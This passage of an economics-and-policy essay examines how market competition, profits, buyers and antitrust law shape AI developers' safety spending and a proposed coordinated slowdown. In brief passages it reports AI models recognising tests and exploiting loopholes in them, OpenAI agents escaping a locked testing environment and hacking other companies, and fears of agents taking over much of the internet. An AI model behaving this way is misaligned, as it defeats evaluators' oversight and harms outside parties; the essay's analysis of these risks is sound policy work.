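- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
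- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The policy adds that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

The first commitment closely resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong's model, where a bigger lead allows more caution. A company with no rivals would always have such a lead. The second commitment depends on trust, the first of Askell's five factors, because Anthropic will bind itself if it has good evidence that its competitors are being careful.

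Competition was probably not the only reason for the new policy. A board member defended it as more flexible, and Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold for AI that automates research "has proven difficult to operationalize." A monopolist would have had the same difficulty. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, reckless developers overtaking a careful one that pauses, "has not yet arisen," so it changed its commitments partly because of what it expected rivals to do. This is fairly good evidence that rivalry affects what developers promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has tested any model less thoroughly.

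### Testing time

Evidence about testing itself is thinner. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. The worked example would predict this, but there are other explanations. OpenAI's framework from the same month describes a move toward automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, with slower expert studies to check those tests. It attributes the more frequent releases to advances in reasoning methods, which can add new abilities with less training. A monopolist with the same methods might also have shortened its reviews.

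Time spent on testing is also an imperfect measure of care. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognize when they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore test for as long as before and still miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues also judged that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, which leaves governments to choose between acting too early and waiting too long.

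They also reported some behavior that would not be expected if companies were simply racing to be first. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Most such measures were voluntary, although a few governments had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

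OpenAI did more safety work in 2026. In July, its agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28 and had delayed parts of the release of Astra, its next model, to strengthen safeguards.

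Outside testing has grown as well. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with independent evaluators, though many questions remained about the evaluators' methods and independence. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organizations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

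OpenAI still had rivals then, so competition doesn't always prevent a developer from adding weeks of safety work. But OpenAI's pause followed an embarrassing failure, and the company might have paused sooner or for longer if it had been alone in the market. A better test would compare how long developers spend on similar models when a rival is about to release a model and when none is. The reports about OpenAI compare different models in different years, so they cannot separate the effects of competition from those of changes in technology.

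### The staff statement of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI research done by AI. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed within days, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by hurrying, whatever the other does.

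The signatories are well placed to know how their employers make decisions, and they signed under their own names. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Such testimony is better evidence of an effect from racing than a company's policy document, because ordinary employees have less need to defend the company's choices.

Executives who wanted to keep going at full speed could also use the statement to blame competitors. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape its wording. Someone who only wanted an excuse would have had little reason to ask for tools that might one day slow their own company, but the request placed no limits on the company while those tools didn't exist.

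The statement is also about the pace of research, not testing or safeguards. A company could feel unable to slow its research and still test each model carefully before releasing it. People sign because they agree, so the number of signatures doesn't show how common the view is among their colleagues.

The statement also offers little support for the idea that fewer companies would mean less pressure. The signatories blame competition between countries as well as companies, and Axios noted fears that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. If all the American developers merged, the combined company would still have Chinese rivals. In the worked example, a single strong rival causes most of the loss of safety.

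## How profits and buyers affect spending on safety

Competition can affect safety even when no company is racing to be first. It tends to lower profits, so a company has less to lose if a disaster ruins it. It also lets customers switch to another company, which can help or harm safety depending on what customers want. Economists have studied both effects in older industries, where they can count bank failures, plane crashes and hospital deaths.

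### Banks with something to lose

A bank's charter is its license to operate, and its charter value is what the owners expect to earn from future business if the bank survives. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used charter value to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance charged banks a fixed rate, however risky their loans, so owners could take risks with insured deposits, keep the gains and leave the insurer with most of the losses. Keeley hypothesized that banks had avoided such risks while their charters were valuable, until growing competition made the charters worth less.

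Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn $10 million for certain, or risky loans that have a 90 percent chance of earning $20 million and a 10 percent chance of ruining the bank. If the bank fails, its owners lose only its future profits, because insurance repays the depositors. If those future profits are worth $100 million, the owners do better with the safe loans, which leave them with $110 million, than with the risky loans, which leave them with an average of 0.9 × $120 million = $108 million. If competition cuts the future profits to $50 million, the owners do better with the risky loans, which leave them with an average of $63 million, compared with $60 million from the safe loans.

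Keeley tested the hypothesis on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that banks took more risk as charter values declined. Many economists and regulators came to accept that competition makes banks more reckless.

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) reviewed the later studies and called the evidence "mixed." They also showed that concentration can make banks riskier, because a bank with few competitors charges more interest, and borrowers who owe more interest have more reason to take risks.

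For example, a business that borrows $100 might choose between a project that returns $120 for certain and one that has a 90 percent chance of returning $122 and otherwise returns nothing. If the interest is $1, the safe project leaves the owner $19, more than the $18.90 that the risky one leaves on average. If the interest is $15, the safe project leaves $5 and the risky one an average of $6.30. The bank earns more on average by charging $15 than by keeping the interest low enough that borrowers choose the safe project, but it may fail if many of its loans go bad at once.

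*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) tested a related model on about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. In both samples, banks that faced more competition were less likely to fail.

The argument about borrowers has no close equivalent in AI, because AI developers don't make their money by lending. Keeley's argument applies more easily, since any company can lose its future profits in a disaster. But economists have studied this question closely in banking and still disagree about whether competition makes banks more or less reckless, so it would be unwise to assume the answer for AI.

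### Airlines and nuclear plants

Airlines offer a more direct test of whether higher profits lead to better safety, because a crash is hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. It compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) with its accidents in the following year, allowing for other influences on risk, such as flight length and the airline's experience.

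A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate fell just short of statistical significance. The association became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it harder to attribute the association to some airlines having managers who are better at both making money and preventing crashes.

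The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines. Rose found no clear relation between profits and accidents at the largest ones. Reports of less serious hazards from 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986 showed the same difference. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reports at small airlines and about 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones, but slightly more at large ones. Airlines have some discretion over what to report, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts. Large airlines may differ because they can borrow more easily when profits are low, or because the safety regulator watches them more closely.

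Rose's data show no rise in accident risk after airline deregulation in 1978, so they don't support the conclusion that competition makes flying more dangerous by squeezing profits. Profits can still affect safety even if competition has little effect on it, because other things also determine profits and because a regulator sets minimum standards whatever an airline earns.

A later study by Peter Madsen covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, Madsen's university, it found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety, although Madsen doubted that they did so consciously. Rose's method could not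 have detected this pattern because it assumed that higher profits always push risk in the same direction. Both studies linked very good results to fewer accidents, but their findings on very bad results differ.

The source of a company's profits can matter more for safety than their size, as it did in nuclear power. Around 2001, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. It found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

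Hausman (2014) reports in a London School of Economics blog post that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation fell after nuclear reactors were sold. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The improvement is more striking because the sales also raised output by 10 percentage points, and a reactor that runs for more hours has more chances for something to go wrong.

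Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $480,000 each day it stands idle. An independent owner bears that whole loss, while a regulated utility had less reason to worry about it because its prices covered its costs plus a return. Fluctuating market prices made the new owners' profits less secure than the utilities' had been, but a safety failure put more of those profits at risk.

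Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, checked the result for unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered problems with data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that the sales improved safety is therefore fairly weak, but nothing in either study suggests that the sales made it worse.

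Hausman also lists reasons for caution. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study assumes it rises and falls with smaller failures. The law limits owners' liability for a catastrophe, so owners leave part of the danger out of their calculations. The incentive to avoid shutdowns depends on a regulator willing to order them. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has little future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

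The point about the regulator matters most for AI, because a developer can often keep selling a model while it investigates an incident. Even OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 was voluntary. If incidents rarely interrupt sales, high profits give a developer much less reason to prevent them.

### What buyers want

Hospitals are probably the best case for the claim that competition can improve safety. Until 2006, local public agencies in England bargained with hospitals over prices and quantities, and doctors referred patients to the hospitals available. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* describes how the government then fixed the price of each treatment and required that every patient have a choice of five hospitals. Hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less, so they had to attract them in other ways.

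*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared areas where hospitals had many potential competitors with areas where they had few. Death rates fell more in the areas with more potential competitors, and treatment did not cost more.

An earlier English reform seems to have had the opposite effect. In the 1990s the government encouraged hospitals to compete for contracts from the public bodies that paid for care. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates after heart attacks. This is probably because buyers could see a hospital's prices more easily than the quality of its care, so hospitals had more to gain from cutting costs than from improving care.

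Fixed prices don't always lead to better safety. Many American states fix the price of a vehicle emissions test, yet competition makes the tests worse. A motorist wants the car to pass, and if it should have failed, other people breathe most of the pollution. The testing station is usually a repair shop that hopes for the motorist's future business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

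Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The researchers had several reasons to think the stations were being lenient rather than testing cleaner cars:

- Competition increased pass rates most for the cars whose results were easiest to fake. Older cars took a tailpipe test, which a dishonest mechanic could get around by testing a different car. Newer ones reported faults through an onboard computer.
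- Stations whose customers were less likely to leave were also less likely to become lenient when competition increased.
- New stations, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones in the face of competition.

Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, but even the sixth had some effect. In the race model with two to eight firms, the second firm caused most of the harm. In emissions testing, having six competitors rather than three still made a difference.

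Credit ratings show a similar problem in a market with far fewer firms. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and prefers a high rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this market until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), whose work Bennett and colleagues discuss, found that ratings rose as a result and became a less accurate guide for investors. Nobody had to break the law for this to happen. The company that chose the agency benefited from a generous rating, while the investors who relied on it bore the cost.

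Patients and motorists differ in what they want and in who suffers from a bad result. To reward safety, buyers also have to be able to tell a safe supplier from a careless one. Savage points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. At three accidents per million departures, someone who takes ten flights a year would wait more than 30,000 years on average for an accident. Such a passenger learns almost nothing from experience about which airline is safer, so passengers can't reward the safer airline even though they bear the harm from accidents.

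### Tsoy's model of a developer and its customers

Many buyers of AI are businesses that build a developer's model into their own products. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much the developer and these businesses would each spend on safety if they cared only about profit. Tsoy's example is competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on the same language model. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

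There is one provider of the model and at least two firms that use it. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, for example by collecting data and training the model to refuse to give legal advice.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

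A firm's cost per sale, not counting the fee, is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how much accidents add to that cost. The firm's own safety data is *k*, and the provider's is *n*. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data does. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Safety spending lowers a firm's costs in this model, so the firm treats it much like spending on a more efficient machine.

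Competition gives the agencies an extra reason to spend on safety. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes some of those sales from the other agencies. When it decides how much to spend, it ignores the sales its rivals lose. If the agencies chose their spending together to maximize their joint profit, they would take those losses into account and spend less.

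The table uses Tsoy's formulas to show how large this effect can be when firms do at least some safety work themselves. It assumes that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents (β = 1) and that the firms' products are moderately similar, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A value of 100 is the safety level that each of two competing firms would choose.

| Number of competing firms | Safety level each firm chooses | Level that maximizes joint profit |
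|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten competing firms, each firm spends more on safety than it would if they all agreed on the most profitable level of safety, and its product is twice as safe. But each product is a third less safe than with two firms. When more firms share the market, each sells less, so reducing accidents per sale saves it less money.

The provider has a different problem. Its safety work benefits every customer, but it pays for that work before it bargains over fees. Suppose that $10 million of extra training would save each of five firms $3 million. Together they would save $15 million, so the work is worth doing, and as a group they would be willing to pay more for it. But each firm bargains separately. If the provider can capture only half of the savings through higher fees, it receives $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the work.

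The provider's reluctance to do safety work doesn't always make the final products less safe. As long as the firms do some safety work of their own, they cut back by the same amount as any extra work the provider does. The products become safer only once the provider does more than the firms would have done anyway. Below that level, its reluctance mostly wastes money, because several firms do work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The provider's incentive to do safety work also grows with the number of firms it serves, so safety can rise again when that number is very large.

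Tsoy suggests that competition between providers would reduce their fees but leave safety spending unchanged. If this were true of AI, the number of frontier developers would hardly affect safety spending. However, Tsoy assumes that providers decide how much to spend on safety after they have found their customers, and that those customers can't easily switch. A provider therefore can't win a rival's customers by offering a safer model. Switching to a safer provider is the main way buyers could reward safety, so the result is weak evidence about how competition between AI developers affects it.

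In the model, shifting part of customers' accident costs to the provider would not change product safety, because the provider would add the expected cost to its fees. New liability for harm that neither side now pays for could increase safety spending, but it would also make the whole business less profitable and reduce the incentive to invest in it.

Tsoy models errors such as toxic language or bad advice, which cause limited harm and become rarer with more training data. Firms that make these errors face fines or lose reputation. The model excludes catastrophic risk. A disaster that mostly harms outsiders, or that could destroy the company responsible, would require a different model.

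### Which developers have secure profits

Developers differ a good deal in what they could lose. Google and Meta have advertising businesses that make large profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable older business and have relied on outside investors to fund much of their spending.

Even the rich companies are now spending heavily. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Next Web, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), reported that the construction boom had pushed both companies into negative free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending, so a company with negative free cash flow may still be very profitable and could save money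 by building more slowly.

Negative free cash flow is therefore weak evidence that a company can't afford safety. The extra month of testing in the earlier example cost $20 million, about one ten-thousandth of Alphabet's planned spending. Even for a much smaller developer, the main drawback of a long test is usually the delay. Heavy investment could still affect safety by making delay more expensive, since chips lose value while a company waits to earn money from them.

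A developer that is losing money now can still have a lot to lose. Charter value depends on expected future profits, and investors may value a company highly for years before it makes any. But those profits may depend on staying close to the frontier, so both a disaster and a delay would threaten them.

Suppose a developer's future profits are worth $500 billion. An extra month of testing would reduce the chance of a ruinous disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which is worth $500 million to the owners. It would also raise the chance of losing an important lead by 2 percentage points, and losing that lead would cost a tenth of the company's value. The expected cost of the delay is then $1 billion, so the owners skip the test. If the company were worth twice as much, both figures would double and the decision would be the same. But if the lead were more secure, the delay might raise the chance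 of losing it by only half a percentage point. The expected cost would then fall to $250 million, and the test would be worth running.

High profits alone may therefore do little for safety if the company could easily lose them to a competitor. This makes concentration less likely to encourage caution in frontier AI, where the few leading firms often overtake one another. Google may be the best candidate for the kind of caution that Keeley described. A scandal over its AI could damage its advertising business, while a month's delay to one model would probably do that business little harm. Google has less reason to be cautious if it believes that chatbots are replacing search, because a delay would then threaten its advertising business too.

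Rose's results suggest that smaller developers with weak finances deserve more attention. A company close to running out of money has a lot to gain if a risky release succeeds and little to lose if it fails, much like the owner of a reactor that will soon close or a bank whose charter is worth little. Madsen's study suggests that a financially healthy company may also cut corners on safety when it is just short of a target, such as the revenue it has promised to investors.

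Even the most valuable developer can lose no more than it is worth. If a disaster would cost the world $2 trillion and ruin a company worth $500 billion, the owners would bear at most a quarter of the cost. Secure profits can make a company more careful about harms up to roughly its own value, but they add much less incentive to prevent the largest ones. Managers may still care about the harm the owners wouldn't bear, for reasons other than profit, and who controls the company affects how far they can act on those reasons.

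### Which harms customers notice

Customers notice some AI failures quickly. If a model makes one error in every ten thousand answers, a business that uses it to answer a million questions a month will see about a hundred errors. The business can compare that error rate with that of another developer's model and switch. Competition between developers should therefore reduce this kind of error, as competition between English hospitals reduced deaths when patients could choose their hospital and prices were fixed. Price competition could weaken the effect if customers notice prices more readily than errors.

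A single customer is unlikely to see much rarer failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion answers, the same business would expect to see it less than once in eighty years, but a developer whose model gives a trillion answers a year would expect a thousand cases annually. The developer may therefore know about the problem while its customers, much like airline passengers, have no way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

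| Harm from AI | Who bears most of it | What customers can see | Likely effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and faulty code | The customer | A good deal, by trying several models | Safer |
| Rare but severe errors in the customer's own systems | The customer | Little until one happens | Small |
| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Outsiders | Very little | Small, or less safe if safeguards annoy customers |
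| Agents that break into other companies' systems | Outsiders, though the customer may face lawsuits | Little until one happens | Unclear |

Safeguards against misuse are the closest match to emissions tests. They may also block harmless requests from a biologist or a security researcher, which gives that customer a reason to switch to a developer whose model answers them. If customers leave, the stricter developer loses business, and the people it was protecting can't reward it because they aren't its customers. In the New York study, new entrants were the most lenient, which suggests that a developer trying to enter the market might be more tempted to loosen its safeguards than one with loyal customers.

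A motorist whose car fails an emissions test nearly always wants a dishonest result, whereas most customers whose requests an AI model refuses would be satisfied by a safeguard that could recognize those requests as harmless. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to build more accurate safeguards as well as weaker ones. Which they choose probably depends on how hard it is to make safeguards accurate, and on whether anyone outside the company checks the result.

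Demand from buyers also can't explain everything that developers do. Several companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, though few paying customers would have minded their absence. The companies may have feared lawsuits, new laws or public anger, or their managers may have cared about people other than their customers.

Work that customers pay for may still reduce some harms to outsiders. Businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, because it might delete their files, and an agent that respects limits is also less likely to break into someone else's computers. Hausman similarly assumes that reactors with fewer small failures are less likely to have a catastrophe. Outsiders benefit least from this work in cases of deliberate misuse, where the model does exactly what its user asked.

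The credit-rating study may be most relevant to the outside evaluators who test AI models. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, a lenient evaluator could attract more work, just as a generous rating agency could. More evaluators would give each developer more chances to find one that approves its model. Competition among evaluators is more likely to improve safety if someone who bears the risk chooses them, such as an insurer or a regulator acting for the public.

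## Whether a few firms can agree to slow down

If competition makes developers hurry, they could agree to slow down. The structure-conduct-performance paradigm implies that this would be easier with fewer firms, and economists have a detailed theory of when such agreements last. They developed it to explain cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, so they usually hoped the agreements would fail.

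### How cartels deal with cheating

The members of a cartel all gain from a high price, but each could gain more by secretly charging a little less and taking the others' customers. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's success therefore depends on whether its members can detect such cuts. A firm that loses a few customers can't tell at first whether a rival cheated or the loss was just bad luck. Stigler thought collusion worked best when prices were public. If a government announces every sealed bid it receives, for example, a cartel can see at once whether a member bid too low.

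Game theorists later turned this idea into a precise condition. Suppose *n* equal firms share a profit of $100 million a month while they keep an agreement. A firm that cheats takes the whole $100 million each month until the others find out, *k* months later. The agreement then collapses, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. The monthly discount factor, *d*, is what a dollar next month is worth today. It is below 1 because firms prefer money sooner and the market may change before the money arrives.

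In millions of dollars, a firm that keeps the agreement can expect future profits worth (100 ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − *d*) today. A firm that cheats can expect 100 × (1 − *d*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *d*). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

*d*^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With four firms and a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the agreement is worth $500 million to each firm. Cheating is worth $452 million if the others take five months to notice and $530 million if they take six, so the agreement holds with a delay of five months but not six. With eight firms, each has a smaller share, and keeping the agreement is worth $250 million to each. Cheating is worth $195 million if the others take two months to notice and $285 million if they take three, so the agreement holds with a delay of two months but not three.

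The table gives the longest delay, in whole months, that an agreement can survive.

| Number of firms | *d* = 0.90 | *d* = 0.95 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 68 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 28 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 20 | None | 1 | 5 |

Concentration matters a good deal here, even within an oligopoly, but patience matters at least as much. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a firm values a dollar a year from now at only 54 cents. That would be very impatient for a cement maker, but perhaps not for an AI developer whose best model may be out of date within months.

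### Secret training runs

A developer can train a more capable model inside its own data centers for months before customers see it. Suppose four developers have agreed to slow down, and each would learn of a secret training run only when the resulting model came out six months later. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the agreement would fail. Two developers could keep it even with a delay of 13 months. If inspectors discovered every secret run within a month, twenty developers could barely keep it. Better monitoring can therefore sustain an agreement that would otherwise require a more concentrated industry.

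These figures change when the agreement is about pace instead of prices, because a developer that cheats still has the better model after the others find out, whereas a cartel member loses its advantage once the others cut their prices too. Suppose some of the developer's new customers stay, so that it goes on earning $20 million a month after it is caught, compared with the $25 million it would have earned by keeping the agreement. The four firms would then have to detect cheating within one month, instead of five, for the agreement to hold. If the developer went on earning $25 million or more, no agreement would hold, however quickly the others noticed.

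On the other hand, a developer with a better model would probably not win every customer, whereas the cheapest seller of cement might. If cheating brought in $50 million a month rather than $100 million, and nothing after it was discovered, the four firms could tolerate a 13-month delay in discovering it.

Cartel members also know what they have agreed on, because a price is a single number. Developers could measure pace by computing power, test scores, release dates or the share of research that AI does, and a company could obey a limit on one while speeding up on another. Anthropic did not publish a paper on how to measure capabilities for this purpose until December 2026.

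Developers would also punish cheating differently from a cartel. A cartel starts a price war, which costs its members money but benefits their customers. Developers would start racing again, which is the danger they wanted to avoid, so a company that feared a disaster might not carry out the threat. The same fear would also make it less tempted to cheat.

Finally, a cartel can fail because outsiders undercut it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders' models, and many of their developers are Chinese companies that an American agreement would not cover. A slowdown of a few months might do the leaders little harm, but a much longer one could let outsiders overtake them.

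### The proposal to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, people at the leading developers were publicly discussing a joint slowdown. In an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. The staff statement on pacing AI research followed in July.

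On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers. Two things had since changed his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

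Amodei wanted developers to keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. An extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
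- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone could verify compliance.

In the cartel model's terms, the evaluators would shorten *k*, the time a developer could cheat before anyone noticed. Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment about pace and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

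*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes what came next. Amodei had written that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so their cooperation had begun before Amodei's essay appeared.

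### The lawsuit

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They claimed this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs asked for an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the losses they can prove.

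The plaintiffs relied on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They described the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public," treating Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They did not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. As Stan explains, they cited Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

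The case rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade." Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts apply it in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

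An agreement to delay models looks like a restriction of output, but its legal risk depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and alert the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had studied the danger and put adequate precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme.

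| Version | What developers do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | Considerable, because a court may apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Still significant, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
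| Pausing requirements | They obey a law that orders them to pause | None |

American courts don't treat tacit coordination of the kind Chamberlin described as a violation of Section 1, so developers could also lawfully slow down if each expected the others to do the same. But they would have no inspectors and no shared definition of pace. An explicit agreement that provided both would have the best chance of lasting, but courts are also most suspicious of that kind of arrangement.

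This distinction also matters for *Buist*. If Altman only praised Amodei's idea, the companies may not have agreed to slow anything. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence of an agreement because it concerns joint work, but companies can work together on safety without promising to delay a product. The plaintiffs would also have trouble proving their losses, since they would have to show how good the companies' models would have been without an agreement.

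An earlier public promise by OpenAI raises a similar problem. Its charter commits it to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety and is close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board. Felstead thinks a promise merely to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone. But the other project would have to accept the help, which might turn the arrangement into an agreement to restrict output.

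### The request for an exemption

Developers approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. Amodei had written of a narrow waiver for certain conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors, so the Trump administration was in effect accusing the developers of building a barrier to entry.

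Felstead had argued for changing antitrust policy a year earlier. He says that cooperation could ease the pressure to neglect safety, but that fear of a lawsuit may prevent it even where it would be legal. He cites as evidence Anthropic's 2024 request for official guidance on what the industry could do together. An article in Lawfare makes a similar argument and suggests that Congress explicitly protect safety cooperation, perhaps by copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats.

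*Buist* supports the argument about fear, because the plaintiffs used Amodei's acknowledgment of the legal problem against his company. Other chief executives with doubts about legality may now keep quiet. Official guidance would offer only limited protection, since consumers and state attorneys general can also sue under federal antitrust law, not just the federal agencies. Only an act of Congress could protect a company from all of them.

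The opposing legal view is that developers don't need an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing principles can distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation or whether the agencies should clarify the rules. Felstead's own analysis gives this view some support. Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason when an industry can't offer its product without cooperation, as when sports teams agree on the size of the field. By statute, the rule of reason also applies to groups that set technical standards, and Felstead suggests exploring whether a shared auditor could qualify as such a group.

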